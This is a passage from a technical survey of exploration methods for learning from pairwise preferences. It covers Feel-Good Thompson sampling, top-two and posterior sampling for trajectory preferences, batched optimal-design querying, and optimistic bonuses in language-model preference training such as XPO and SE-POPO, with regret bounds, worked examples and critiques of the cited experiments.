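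| Algorithm | How it chooses the two responses | Regret for linear rewards, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| MaxInP | Keeps the promising responses and compares the pair whose difference is most uncertain | d√T |
| CoLSTIM | Adds random noise to each estimated reward and takes the best, then picks a rival with a high estimate and an uncertain difference | d√T |
| Sta'D | Combines a staged optimistic method with adaptive selection of pairs | √(dT log K) |
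| FGTS.CDB | Takes the best response under each of two independent draws | d√T |

Sta'D has the better bound when there are few responses. With d = 15 features and 32 responses, its bound is about 7√T, compared with 15√T for the others. The lower bound of d√T does not rule this out, because it assumes that the responses fill the unit ball. The advantage disappears if the number of responses is exponential in d.

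FGTS.CDB's main advantage is in choosing responses. It only has to maximise one sampled reward function at a time, which may be feasible even when the set of responses is infinite. MaxInP has to identify which responses are still promising, and CoLSTIM has to perturb each response separately. But FGTS.CDB has to sample from a complicated posterior, which can require a lot of computation.

### Sampling with Langevin dynamics

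Li and colleagues sample approximately, using Langevin dynamics. Let I(θ) be the sum of the past losses L minus the logarithm of the prior, so that the posterior is proportional to exp(−I(θ)). The sampler repeats the update

θ ← θ − δ∇I(θ) + √(2δ) ξ,

where δ is a step size and ξ is fresh standard normal noise. The gradient pulls θ towards values with high posterior probability, and the noise keeps it from settling at the peak. With very small steps and enough of them, the distribution of θ approaches the posterior.

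Larger steps distort the sampled distribution. For a one-dimensional normal posterior with variance 1/n, a step size of δ makes the sampler's variance too large by a factor of 1/(1 − nδ/2). With δ = 0.005, this factor is 1.3 at n = 100 and 4 at n = 300, and at n = 400 the sampler no longer converges. The step size therefore has to shrink as data accumulate.

The added term makes sampling harder. The logarithm of the ordinary logistic posterior has a single peak if the prior is uniform or normal, but adding a maximum over responses can create several. Computing a full gradient also requires finding the best response to every past prompt. With 32 responses per prompt, that means checking 80,000 responses after 2,500 rounds.

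### Experiments with FGTS.CDB

Li and colleagues tested the algorithm only on synthetic data. They used 2,500 rounds, 32 arms and 5, 10 or 15 features, each equal to 1 or −1. They drew the true weights as a random unit vector and generated preferences from the logistic link. They set η = 1 and μ = 0.1/√T. For MaxInP, CoLSTIM and a related optimistic method, MaxPairUCB, they chose the best tuning parameter from 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10.

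FGTS.CDB had much lower regret than these baselines in all three dimensions, and its results varied less between runs. Li and colleagues give the number of runs as 10 in one place and 30 in another.

The comparison probably doesn't test the posterior in the theorem. Li and colleagues start with a step size of δ = 0.005 and describe a decay rate of 0.99 after each round. If the step size shrinks by 1% per round, it is about 23,000 times smaller by round 1,000. Unless the sampler takes a huge number of steps per round, θ barely moves after that. The algorithm would explore early and then become nearly greedy, which may suit a short, easy problem better than the exact method.

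Li and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the algorithm did well with μ = 0, which removes the added term. Zhang's theory offers an explanation. Bayesian regret bounds, like the one for PbTS, need no extra optimism. Random unit vectors are typical problems for a broad, symmetric prior, unlike the problem in the example where nearly all of the prior undervalues the best action.

### Does the added term help in practice?

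In Zhang's simulation with numerical rewards, the added term reduced regret, averaged over 100 runs, but the prior was very pessimistic. There are 100 features, and the best arm's reward depends only on the first weight, whose true value is 1. The prior for that weight has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, so the true value is ten standard deviations from the mean. At the start, ordinary Thompson sampling chooses the best arm only about 2% of the time.

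Anand and Liaw (2025), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits*, ran a much broader test, again with numerical rewards. They compared several approximate samplers with and without the term. In a linear problem with 20 features and 10,000 rounds, the average regret over 10 runs was:

| Sampler | λ = 0 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langevin | 62.6 | 62.7 | 50.8 | 235.8 | 612.7 |
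| Langevin with a correction for step size | 61.3 | 62.7 | 63.7 | 212.8 | 528.3 |

The drop to 50.8 is weak evidence of a benefit because it does not appear with the corrected sampler. Large values of λ clearly do harm, but Zhang's formula suggests a λ of about 0.017 for a problem of this size. This is only a rough guide, because the rewards and posteriors are scaled differently. At 0.01, the closest value tested, the term made almost no difference.

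Anand and Liaw state in their abstract that Feel-Good sampling generally beats ordinary Thompson sampling in linear and logistic problems. But in their main results, which use λ = 0.5, every sampler had lower average regret on linear problems without the Feel-Good term, and the logistic results were mixed. With neural networks, adding the term to the Langevin sampler increased average regret on four of six datasets (from 1,706 to 2,882 on one set of handwritten digits) and reduced it by 1% or less on the other two. They suggest that noise from training the network already provides enough exploration.

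Reward noise may also matter. Li and Gu developed a version whose regret bound depends on the total noise variance instead of the number of rounds, T. If rewards are noiseless, the bound grows with T only through logarithmic factors. In simulations with five features, the added term helped when about one round in ten was noisy, but its best weight was close to zero when nearly every round was noisy. This fits the idea that optimism is most useful when a single trial of a neglected action is informative.

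Their algorithm does not apply directly to preferences because it requires the variance before it acts. If a person prefers a response with probability p, the variance of the answer is p(1 − p), which depends on the unknown reward difference and on the pair the learner is about to choose.

In *LLM Routing with Dueling Feedback*, Chiang, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) apply FGTS.CDB to a more practical problem, choosing which language model should answer each query. They simulate preferences from benchmark scores on one dataset and build rewards from ChatGPT's comparisons on another. In an initial test with standard text embeddings as features, regret kept growing at a nearly constant rate. Embeddings tuned to reflect each model's strengths worked much better. The main experiments compare embeddings rather than exploration methods, so they show that FGTS.CDB can work with good features, but not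 that its added term is responsible.

### Towards trajectories

The theory for numerical rewards has advanced further. In *High-Probability Regret Bounds for Feel-Good Thompson Sampling*, Li, Zhao and Gu (2026) prove the first high-probability regret bounds for both the cumulative and the current-step forms of the algorithm. For linear rewards, making the bound hold with probability at least 1 − δ adds a term of order √T log(1/δ), whereas applying Markov's inequality to a bound on expected regret would multiply the whole bound by 1/δ. They leave reinforcement learning to future work.

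Feel-Good methods already have expected-regret bounds in reinforcement learning with numerical rewards. Zhang's version covers unknown but deterministic transitions and favours value functions that predict a high total reward from the first state. In 2024, Li and colleagues named an extension to trajectory preferences as a next step, but nobody seems to have published one.

Adding the feel-good term to PbTS would require the sampler to solve a planning problem for every candidate model it considers, because the term gives more weight to models under which the best policy has a large lead over the comparator. PbTS itself plans only once per round. Sampling value functions instead would avoid the extra planning, because each one already contains the value of the first state. But Feng and Fu's method for doing this with preferences requires known transitions.

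## Choosing informative comparisons: top-two sampling and experimental design

Regret counts every poor attempt the learner makes while learning. If the learner practises in a simulator, or if users only ever see the finished system, those attempts do little harm and the quality of the final policy matters more. Simple regret measures this quality as the value of the best policy minus the value of the single policy the learner outputs at the end. In *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) aim for low simple regret and start from comparisons already collected. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) collect pairs of trajectories in batches and use optimal design to decide which pairs to ask about.

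Low cumulative regret implies fairly low simple regret. If a learner's cumulative regret grows as √T, a policy picked at random from its past policies has expected simple regret of order 1/√T. But if only the final policy matters, the learner can choose more informative comparisons even when they incur more regret during learning.

### Top-two sampling

Russo proposed top-two Thompson sampling in 2016 for finding the best of several single actions. The learner draws a model from the posterior and notes its best action, then keeps drawing until it gets a model with a different best action. With preference feedback, the natural version compares these two best actions.

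In the earlier example with policies X and Y, suppose that X has won four more comparisons than Y, so that the probability that X is better is 0.98. Two independent draws now disagree only 3.5% of the time, so the learner compares X with Y about once in 28 rounds. If X is better, extending its lead from four to six takes more than 100 rounds on average. With redrawing, every round compares X with Y, and the same progress takes about four rounds. Each of these rounds adds 1 to the regret because one of the two policies is always worse, but this doesn't affect simple regret.

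Agnihotri and colleagues describe their algorithm, Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning (PSPL), as inspired by top-two sampling. But PSPL does not redraw when both draws give the same policy, so each episode follows the same steps as a round of Dueling Posterior Sampling. In large problems two draws rarely give exactly the same policy, so redrawing would matter mainly near the end. Unlike Dueling Posterior Sampling, PSPL uses existing data and, after K episodes, returns the best policy for the most probable rewards and transitions.

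### A rater with limited competence

PSPL begins with N comparisons from a rater who may be careless or mistaken. The true reward weights are θ, but the rater judges by their own version, ϑ, which equals θ plus independent normal errors with standard deviation 1/λ. The rater prefers τ to τ′ with probability

Φ(β ϑ·[φ(τ) − φ(τ′)]),

where Φ is the logistic link and φ(τ) is the list of features of a trajectory. A large β describes a careful rater and a large λ a knowledgeable one. β is one over the temperature in Novoseller and colleagues' simulations.

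The two parameters enter the posterior in different ways. The answers provide evidence about ϑ, and β determines how strong that evidence is. A penalty of (λ²/2)‖θ − ϑ‖² then links ϑ to the true weights. Careless errors therefore average out over many comparisons, but the rater's misconceptions do not. Suppose there are two actions whose true rewards are independent standard normal variables. Even after unlimited comparisons, the learner only finds out which action the rater believes is better:

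| λ | Chance that the rater believes in the worse action | Average loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.165 |
| 10 | 3.2% | 0.003 |
| 50 | 0.6% | 0.0001 |

Asking new questions does not help, because in PSPL the same rater also answers the online questions. A second rater whose misconceptions are independent of the first rater's would help, and Agnihotri and colleagues note that their method extends to several raters.

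PSPL takes β and λ as inputs. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest estimating β by maximum likelihood or from how evenly the actions in the dataset are spread. They concede that λ cannot really be estimated, because one rater supplies only one ϑ.

### The simple-regret bound

For S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, the main theorem gives a simple regret of order

√(δ₂ S²AH³ / K),

up to logarithms, with high probability. Here δ₂ bounds the chance that a policy estimated from the offline data alone is wrong. To construct that policy, the proof counts how often each action appears in winning trajectories, subtracts how often it appears in losing ones, and picks the action with the highest net count in each state. δ₂ shrinks exponentially as N grows.

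The proof has serious gaps. It compares a policy's value under the sampled model with its value under the true one. Wrong transitions and wrong rewards both contribute to the difference, but the proof bounds only the error from transitions. As a result, the bound goes to zero as K grows for any fixed λ. The table shows that this cannot be right when the rater has lasting misconceptions.

The bound also doesn't depend on which states and actions the offline data cover. With 1,000 comparisons and a bound of 0.5 on the rater's error rate, δ₂ is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, even if no trajectory in the dataset included the best action. The formula for that error rate also appears to have a sign error, since it gives less knowledgeable raters a lower error rate. With the sign corrected, the argument works only for very knowledgeable raters. For example, λ must be above about 42 if there are 1,000 comparisons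 and 12 features, the features of a trajectory sum to at most 1 in absolute value, and the closest pair differs by 0.1 in total reward.

So the theorem does not show how much the offline data help. The algorithm is still reasonable, because a Bayesian learner should condition on all the data available.

### Approximate draws

The exact posterior has no simple formula, so Agnihotri and colleagues approximate it by bootstrapping. To draw a sample, the learner keeps each online comparison with probability 0.75 and each offline one with probability 0.6, and shifts the centre of the prior by a random amount. It then finds the rewards and transitions that best fit the remaining data and the shifted prior, and uses them as an approximate posterior sample.

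These draws probably vary less than true posterior draws. Once the data outweigh the prior, a standard calculation gives them a standard deviation of √((1 − q)/q) times the correct one, where q is the probability of keeping a comparison. This ratio is 58% for the online data and 82% for the offline data, whereas q = 0.5 would give the correct spread. The practical version also outputs the policy from one last random draw instead of the policy for the most probable model, so the final answer contains some exploration noise that no longer serves a purpose.

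### Experiments with PSPL

Agnihotri and colleagues ran PSPL on RiverSwim and Mountain Car with 1,000 offline comparisons, λ = 50 and β = 10. They compared it with Dueling Posterior Sampling, initialized with the same offline data, and with the optimistic algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues, which received no offline data. PSPL had lower simple and cumulative regret than both. It also did better than two methods that train a policy on the offline comparisons alone.

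In tests with five runs per setting, more data, a larger β and a larger λ each reduced regret. PSPL did worse with wrong values of β or λ but still beat the baselines. It also beat them when the simulated rater always picked the trajectory they scored higher.

The comparison with Dueling Posterior Sampling is the most informative because both methods choose their policies the same way. PSPL's advantage therefore probably comes from its model of the answers or its sampling method. The experiments do not separate these two possible causes or test whether redrawing until the policies differ would help further.

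A larger test used Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of more than 500,000 human choices between generated images for about 35,000 prompts. An image generator starts from noise and removes it in steps, so Agnihotri and colleagues treated the 50 steps for one image as a trajectory. PSPL's final images scored higher than those of Dueling Posterior Sampling over five runs. The images were scored automatically, with 70% of the weight on a model of human preferences and 30% on a model of visual appeal.

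The learning problem was also much smaller than one would expect from the dataset. The reward had three features at each step: how well the final image matched the prompt, the size of the predicted noise, and the step number. The step numbers add up to the same total for every image, so they cancel in any comparison and leave only two reward weights to learn.

### Random rewards and a learning oracle

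Schlaginhaufen and colleagues assume a logistic link and rewards that are linear in d known features, but they place almost no restrictions on the transitions. Instead, they assume an oracle that takes reward weights and, with high probability, returns a policy within ε of the best one for those weights. The oracle can be an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that trains in the environment, so the learner does not need a model of the transitions.

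Their first algorithm, Randomized Preference Optimization (RPO), resembles Wu and Sun's PR-LSVI. It draws noisy reward weights and chooses the comparator in the same way, but it passes the weights to the oracle instead of using value iteration. With high probability, its regret is at most of order

√(κd³T),

up to logarithms. PR-LSVI's bound grows with d³ instead of d^(3/2), a difference of a factor of about 32 for d = 10. But PR-LSVI's regret includes the cost of learning the transitions. RPO's regret leaves out whatever the oracle loses while practising.

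The analysis covers discounted rewards, where κ can be large enough to be a severe problem. If each reward lies between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, total discounted rewards can differ by up to 100, which makes κ about 3 × 10⁴³.

A second version of RPO aims for low simple regret by centring the noise on zero instead of on the estimated weights, so the sampled rewards carry no information about what the person likes. They tend to be large in directions that past comparisons have covered poorly, so the oracle returns a policy that differs from the comparator in those directions. In each round, the new policy's sampled lead over the comparator has at least an 8.6% chance of matching or exceeding the largest error that the current confidence set allows in any policy's lead. The method therefore solves one ordinary learning problem per round instead of searching for the most uncertain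 pair, which is intractable, but this introduces an extra factor of √d in the error.

After T rounds, the learner averages all its estimates of the weights and uses the oracle to find the best policy for that average. This policy's simple regret is at most of order √(κd³/T). With d = 10 and κ = 5.1, getting within 0.1 of the best policy takes about 510,000 comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms. Choosing a random past policy from the first version would give the same rate on average, but the second version's guarantee is stronger because it holds with high probability for one specific policy.

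### Asking in batches

RPO needs an answer in every round before it can continue. LRPO-OD, the second algorithm from Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, collects many pairs of trajectories before requesting any answers. While collecting them, it keeps its estimate fixed and draws fresh noise in each round. The comparator is the best policy for the current estimate.

As in PR-LSVI, the learner records its past questions in a matrix, V = λI + Σ xxᵀ, where λ is now a small constant. The determinant of V measures the total information, because the volume of the region of plausible weights is proportional to 1/√det V. The batch ends when asking about every pair in it would multiply the determinant by more than 1 + C, for a chosen constant C. The learner then picks questions one at a time, each time choosing the pair that increases the determinant most. It stops when the determinant reaches the value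 the full batch would have given, or when it has picked about as many questions as there are pairs. The person can answer all the chosen questions in one sitting.

LRPO-OD only has to choose from a list of pairs it has already collected. This is easy and, unlike Zhan and colleagues' use of optimal design, requires no search over policies.

Suppose that a robot's reward depends on speed and smoothness, and that V starts as the identity matrix. A batch contains nine pairs that differ only in speed, with x = (1, 0), and one that differs only in smoothness, with x = (0, 1). Asking about all ten gives a V with 10 and 2 on its diagonal and a determinant of 20. The design alternates between the two kinds of pair, and the determinant rises through 2, 4, 6, 9, 12 and 16 to 20 after seven questions. The variances below leave out a common factor:

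| Questions asked | Speed | Smoothness | Determinant | Variance for speed | Variance for smoothness | Variance for the trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten pairs | 9 | 1 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Threshold of 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 12 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Designed batch | 4 | 3 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The last column is for a trajectory that is faster but less smooth than the alternative. The learner gets more information about this trade-off from seven designed questions than from all ten original ones, because the ninth question about speed adds very little. However, the designed questions leave the learner less certain about speed alone.

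The middle row shows Wu and Sun's rule with σ = 1 when the speed pairs come first. The rule skips the last four speed pairs but cannot make up for the shortage of smoothness pairs. The design can make up for it by repeating the same pair three times, provided the three answers are independent.

Batching and design increase the regret bound only by a constant factor. The number of batches is at most

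(d / log(1 + C)) × log(1 + TM²/(λd)),

where M limits the size of a trajectory's features. With d = 10, C = 1, M = 1 and λ close to 1, 10,000 rounds need at most about 100 batches. The early batches are short, because the determinant grows quickly at first, and the later ones are long.

### Results on a simulated pole

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested their algorithms on Cartpole, a simulated task in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. A program generated the preferences from the task's built-in reward. The oracle was PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, with 30 update steps per round. Each of the 10 runs had 30 rounds of five trajectory pairs, so RPO used at most 150 comparisons per run.

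RPO, LRPO-OD and a batched version without optimal design all performed about as well as PPO, which was given 4,915,200 numerical values of the true reward. LRPO-OD reached the highest performance and asked clearly fewer questions than the others. It needed fewer than even the batched version without optimal design, so the reduction came from choosing the questions and not just from batching them. In the pure-exploration experiments, the final policies were also good, but performance during training was poor, as expected.

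RPO needed less feedback but much more computation. The baseline's count corresponds to 50 PPO training steps of 98,304 rewards each. If PPO used as much simulation per training step inside RPO, 30 rounds of 30 training steps would take about 88 million simulated steps, 18 times as many as the baseline. This tradeoff is worthwhile for Cartpole, where a whole run took under three minutes on one computer, but might not be for a physical robot.

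The noise in these experiments was also far smaller than the theorem requires. Its scale grew only from about 1 to 3.4 and did not depend on κ. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues acknowledge that simple control tasks with synthetic feedback are a limited test.

### What each method saves

Threshold querying, PSPL and LRPO-OD economise on different things:

| | Threshold querying | PSPL | LRPO-OD |
|---|---|---|---|
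| New questions | Only when two draws disagree enough | One per episode | Up to about one per collected pair |
| Waits for answers | After each question | After each episode | After each batch |
| Planning | Once per round | Twice per episode | Once per round and once per batch |
| Main saving | Labels | Labels, by reusing old ones | Waiting time, and often labels |
| Main sacrifice | Higher regret | No control of regret during learning | No guaranteed saving in labels |

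Only threshold querying has a proven limit on labels that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Sekhari and colleagues' lower bound implies that LRPO-OD cannot have such a limit while keeping its √T regret. For example, if there is one feature and every pair has x = 1, all queries are equally informative, so the design has no reason to select some pairs over others and queries every pair in every batch. In the earlier example of this kind, threshold querying with a threshold of 0.1 stopped after 127 queries.

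LRPO-OD therefore saves the most when exploration produces many near-duplicates and a few unusual pairs. It suits projects where computation is plentiful and people answer in scheduled sessions. Threshold querying suits a person who is available throughout but tires easily, if someone can choose a sensible ε. PSPL suits projects that already have a large set of comparisons from a knowledgeable rater, since asking the same rater more questions cannot correct what that rater has misunderstood.

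A learner could also combine the two rules by dropping pairs below a threshold before designing each batch. This should limit the number of labels and keep the waits short, though neither group has analysed it.

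## Posterior sampling and optimism in language model training

A language model's response is a trajectory in which each step adds a token (a word or part of one). The next state is the text so far plus the new token, so the learner already knows the transitions. But computing an exact posterior over reward models with billions of weights is infeasible. So is finding the best response under a sampled reward model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens. Researchers who use posterior sampling approximate both the posterior and the best response. Others add an optimistic bonus to the language model's training objective.

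### Ensembles as approximate posteriors

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, represent uncertainty with an epistemic neural network, a reward model that takes an extra input called the epistemic index. The more its predictions vary across indices, the more uncertain it is. Their version is an ensemble of ten small networks, and the index selects one of them. Each network reads the embedding, a list of numbers that a fixed language model computes for a prompt and response. Picking a network at random replaces a draw from the posterior.

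All ten networks train on the same comparisons, but each starts from different random weights, and training penalises it for moving far from them. The networks' outputs therefore tend to be similar for responses like those in the data and to differ for other responses.

When a reward model gives response A a 50% chance of beating B, raters may be evenly split, or nearly all of them may prefer the same response without the learner knowing which. Only in the second case would more answers settle which response is better. Predicting one rater's answer cannot distinguish the two cases, but predicting two raters' answers jointly can, because the raters would agree half of the time in the first case and nearly always in the second. Dwaracherla and colleagues found that the ensemble predicted single answers about as well as one network but was much better at joint predictions.

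The ensemble is still a rough substitute for a posterior. All ten networks share one fixed embedding, so if the embedding leaves out some quality that people care about, the ensemble cannot represent uncertainty about it.

### Double Thompson sampling over candidate responses

For each prompt, Dwaracherla and colleagues sample 100 candidate responses from the language model. The learner draws a network and selects the candidate with the highest reward under it. To choose a second response, it draws again until a different candidate has the highest reward. If 30 attempts fail, it picks the second response at random from the candidates.

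They call this double Thompson sampling, after Wu and Liu's bandit algorithm, but the redrawing makes it closer to Russo's top-two sampling. An earlier ensemble method, in *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models* (2023), draws one model per prompt and uses it to generate both responses, so the comparison is not between two hypotheses.

With ten networks, the redrawing can fail fairly often. If nine networks favour the same response, 30 attempts miss the tenth network about 4% of the time. If all ten agree, every attempt fails, and the person compares the favourite with a random candidate. This gives some protection when all ten networks favour the wrong response.

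Dwaracherla and colleagues compared the method with three others:

- **Passive exploration** compares two random responses from the language model.
- **Boltzmann exploration** favours responses with high estimated rewards but ignores uncertainty.
- **Infomax** picks the pair for which the networks' predicted preference probabilities vary most.

A larger reward model, built on Gemini Pro and trained on human comparisons, simulated the raters. Double Thompson sampling performed best on average over five runs. It needed only about a tenth as many queries to match the performance of 30,000 passive queries. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind, perhaps because it kept selecting responses already known to be poor.

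These comparisons were seldom on the flat part of the logistic curve. When asked the same question twice, the simulator gave the same answer about 62% of the time. If every pair had the same reward difference, the better response would win about 74% of comparisons, and the difference would be about 1.1. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well the method works when κ is large.

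Dwaracherla and colleagues also did not update the language model. They improved its output only by sampling 100 responses and choosing the one with the highest estimated reward. A response that the model produces once in 10,000 attempts has about a 1% chance of being among those 100, so this kind of exploration rarely finds responses that the model was unlikely to write.

### Updating the language model during exploration

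In *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) update the language model as answers arrive, so the candidates improve over time. Their system, SEA, also uses an ensemble of small networks on top of a fixed transformer. It samples candidates from the current language model and picks the one that a randomly drawn network scores highest.

How SEA chooses the rival response depends on who rates the responses. If the raters are users of a live product, both responses should be good, so SEA redraws a network until it finds one with a different favourite. If they are paid annotators, only the final model matters, so SEA picks the rival for which the networks disagree most about the probability of beating the first response. The first case corresponds to minimizing cumulative regret, and the second to minimizing simple regret.

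SEA also trains the language model on extra labels from randomly drawn networks in the ensemble, alongside the rater's labels. These extra labels push the language model towards responses that at least one network rates highly, so that later candidates include such responses. SEA does not train the ensemble on the extra labels, because the ensemble would then learn from its own predictions.

Liu and colleagues tested SEA on summarising posts, with Pythia language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The preferred response was always the one that a reward model scored higher. SEA needed between a fifth and a half as many queries as passive online training. In an ablation, using the ensemble to choose responses improved the results, and adding its artificial labels improved them further, so exploration explains only part of SEA's advantage.

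Redrawing gave the best responses during training, and the rule for annotators gave the best final model. Choosing the most uncertain pair without regard to reward gave the worst responses during training but a better final model than redrawing did. Liu and colleagues suggest that redrawing tends to produce two similarly good responses, from which the language model learns less.

### Results at larger scale

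In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemma model with nine billion parameters on up to 200,000 varied prompts, with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro as the rater. The paper shares three authors with the four-author 2024 work on double Thompson sampling.

Their ensemble has 100 members. Each member sums the outputs of a small, fixed random network and a larger trained one. Where there are data, the trained network learns to compensate for the random one. Elsewhere, the members disagree because their random networks differ. The whole ensemble adds less than 5% to the number of parameters.

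For each prompt, the learner generates 16 responses and queries the pair whose predicted preference probability varies most across the ensemble. This is essentially the infomax rule that performed worse than double Thompson sampling in 2024, but Asghari and colleagues do not include the latter in the new comparison. Infomax may work better here because the candidates come from a language model that keeps improving, so fewer queries involve poor responses. The method uses an approximate posterior but doesn't choose responses by sampling from it.

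Measuring disagreement in probabilities also avoids a weakness of PbTS, which may use thousands of queries to distinguish a reward difference of 9 from one of 10. The predicted preference probabilities for these two differences are less than 0.0001 apart, so infomax would almost always choose another pair.

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method matched a standard offline method that used 200,000. The offline method collects all its comparisons from the original language model before training, so the tenfold reduction in labels comes from both exploration and updating the model during data collection. The reduction also depends on a small positive constant that Asghari and colleagues add to each reinforcement signal, because performance eventually collapsed without it.

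They also project that a million labels would match a billion offline labels, a saving of 1,000 times. This comes from fitting the curve

win rate = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

to each method, where n is the number of labels and a and b are fitted constants. If the saving is 10 at 20,000 labels and 1,000 at a million, the fitted b for their method must be about 2.2 times that for the offline method. The projection assumes that this ratio holds up to a billion offline labels, 5,000 times as many as there were training prompts. The tenfold saving is a measured result, but the thousandfold one is very speculative.

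### Optimism inside direct preference optimisation

The optimistic methods start from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO assumes that the goal is to maximise reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model π₀, usually the model before preference training. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities are from those of π₀. For this goal, the best language model π satisfies

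r(y) − r(y′) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − β log(π(y′)/π₀(y′))

for any two responses y and y′ to the same prompt. So each language model implies a set of reward differences, and DPO can fit the model directly to the answers.

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) shows that online DPO can fail if the reference model rarely produces the best response, because the learner cannot discover that a response is good without generating it. In an example with two responses, online DPO can remain at least 1/8 below the best regularised value for ½e^(1/(8β)) rounds, which is about 134,000 rounds for β = 0.01.

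Their algorithm, XPO, draws one response from the current language model and a comparator z from π₀. After each answer, it chooses the π that minimises

α Σ log π(z) − Σ log Φ(β log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − β log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))).

Both sums run over past rounds. Here Φ is the logistic function, y⁺ is the response the person preferred, and y⁻ is the other one. The first sum is the exploration bonus, and α sets its strength. The second is the ordinary DPO objective.

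The bonus lowers the probability of responses that came from the reference model, which leaves more probability for other responses. It amounts to optimism because of another property of the best model,

β log(π(z)/π₀(z)) = r(z) − V,

where V is the highest regularised value that any language model could achieve for the prompt. A low log π(z) therefore means that V is far above r(z). Apart from a constant, minimising α log π(z) is the same as maximising (α/β)(V − r(z)), the amount by which the best policy beats the comparator. The added term in FGTS.CDB also favours models with a large lead over the rival, but FGTS.CDB then samples from the resulting distribution, whereas XPO takes the single model with the best score.

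### The bonus with two responses

Suppose the reference model π₀ gives response A 99% of the time and B 1% of the time, and β = 0.1. If the implied rewards are equal, π has the same probabilities as π₀. If B's implied reward is 0.5 higher, π gives B 60% of the time and log π(A) falls from −0.01 to −0.92. If it is 1 higher, π gives B 99.6% of the time and log π(A) falls to −5.4. A learner that has only compared A with itself has no evidence against B's reward being this much higher, so the bonus favours language models that give B more often.

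The answers can then correct a mistake. Each past round in which z was A pushes B's implied lead up with strength (α/β)π(B), which is at most α/β. Each time A beats B, the DPO term pushes the lead down with strength at least 1/2, while the lead is not negative. If α/β = 0.01, one win for A outweighs at least 50 rounds of the bonus.

By the same formula, the bonus starts at only 1% of its full strength, because π(B) is initially 0.01. If the reference model gave B once in a million responses, the bonus would start at a millionth of its full strength. Training by gradient steps could therefore take a very long time to reach the optimistic solution, even if that solution has by far the best objective value. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the objective is non-convex and expect it to become harder to optimise as β shrinks, but their theorem assumes that the learner finds the exact minimum.

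### The guarantee for XPO and two related methods

XPO's theorem covers problems with deterministic transitions and random starting states, which include language generation. It assumes that the class of language models contains the best regularised one, and that |log(π/π₀)| never exceeds V_max/β for any model and response. With high probability, after T rounds the best model found is within order

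(V_max + R_max) e^(2R_max) √(C log N / T)

of the optimum, up to logarithms. Here R_max is the range of total rewards, N is the number of candidate language models, and C is coverability, measured over whole responses instead of single steps. The bound does not grow exponentially with 1/β, so XPO can improve on online DPO when the reference model rarely produces good responses. However, it is proportional to e^(2R_max), roughly κ². The same factor makes the theorem's bonus very weak. With R_max = 5, it divides α by about 22,000.

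Two other groups independently proposed similar bonuses just before XPO appeared: Cen and colleagues in Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization (VPO), and Shenao Zhang and colleagues in Self-Exploring Language Models (SELM). All three methods search for rewards that fit the answers and allow a high regularised value. According to Xie and colleagues, VPO has a guarantee only for linear contextual bandits, with an exponential dependence on the regularisation parameter, and SELM has no guarantee on the number of samples. Both groups reported that exploration helped in their experiments.

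### Removing the exponential factor

Xie and colleagues describe exponential dependence on the reward range as an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, show that it is avoidable under certain assumptions. (Wen Sun is also one of the authors of this work.)

A weak comparator makes good responses hard to tell apart. If the best response has a reward of 10, the current one 9 and the comparator 0, both beat the comparator more than 99.98% of the time. Against a comparator with a reward of 9, the best response wins 73% of the time and the current one 50%.

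Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SE-POPO, therefore improves its comparator in stages. In each stage, the comparator comes from a fixed language model called the sampler. The learner aims for a high probability of beating the sampler, and the exploration bonus is the average of this probability under the implied rewards. If the sampler is much worse than the best policy, the learner must improve its reward substantially to beat the sampler nearly as often as the best policy would. The improved model becomes the sampler for the next stage. After about R_max stages, the sampler is good enough that comparisons with it separate the best responses.

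A lemma makes this precise. If the current response y is at most 1 better than the comparator y′, and y★ is the best response, then

r(y★) − r(y) ≤ 20R_max [P(y★ beats y′) − P(y beats y′)].

So a small loss in preference probability implies a small loss in reward, without the exponential factor. SE-POPO finds a language model within ε of the best using a number of samples of order

d R_max⁷ log N / ε²,

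up to logarithms, where N is now the number of candidate reward functions. For comparison, the number of samples in XPO's bound contains the factor e^(4R_max):

| Reward range | e^(4R_max) | R_max⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 1 |
| 5 | 490 million | 78,125 |
| 10 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 10 million |

The theorem also assumes that preference probabilities are linear in d known features, the class contains the true reward function, β shrinks faster than 1/√T, and the KL divergence between the best policy and the reference model is moderate. If the reference model gives the best response once in a million attempts, this divergence is about 14, which is easily small enough.

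The linearity assumption is the most restrictive. The Bradley-Terry model applies a logistic function to reward differences, so even if rewards are linear in a few features, the preference probabilities may be linear only in a much larger set. Some of the difficulty could then reappear as a larger d. Chen and colleagues extend the theorem to a more general complexity measure, but such measures can also be large for logistic models.

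The mechanism is still useful and resembles Kayal and colleagues' method of gradually restricting comparisons to close competitors. Wu and Sun's algorithms already use a comparator that improves with the learner, but their bounds do not reflect this improvement.

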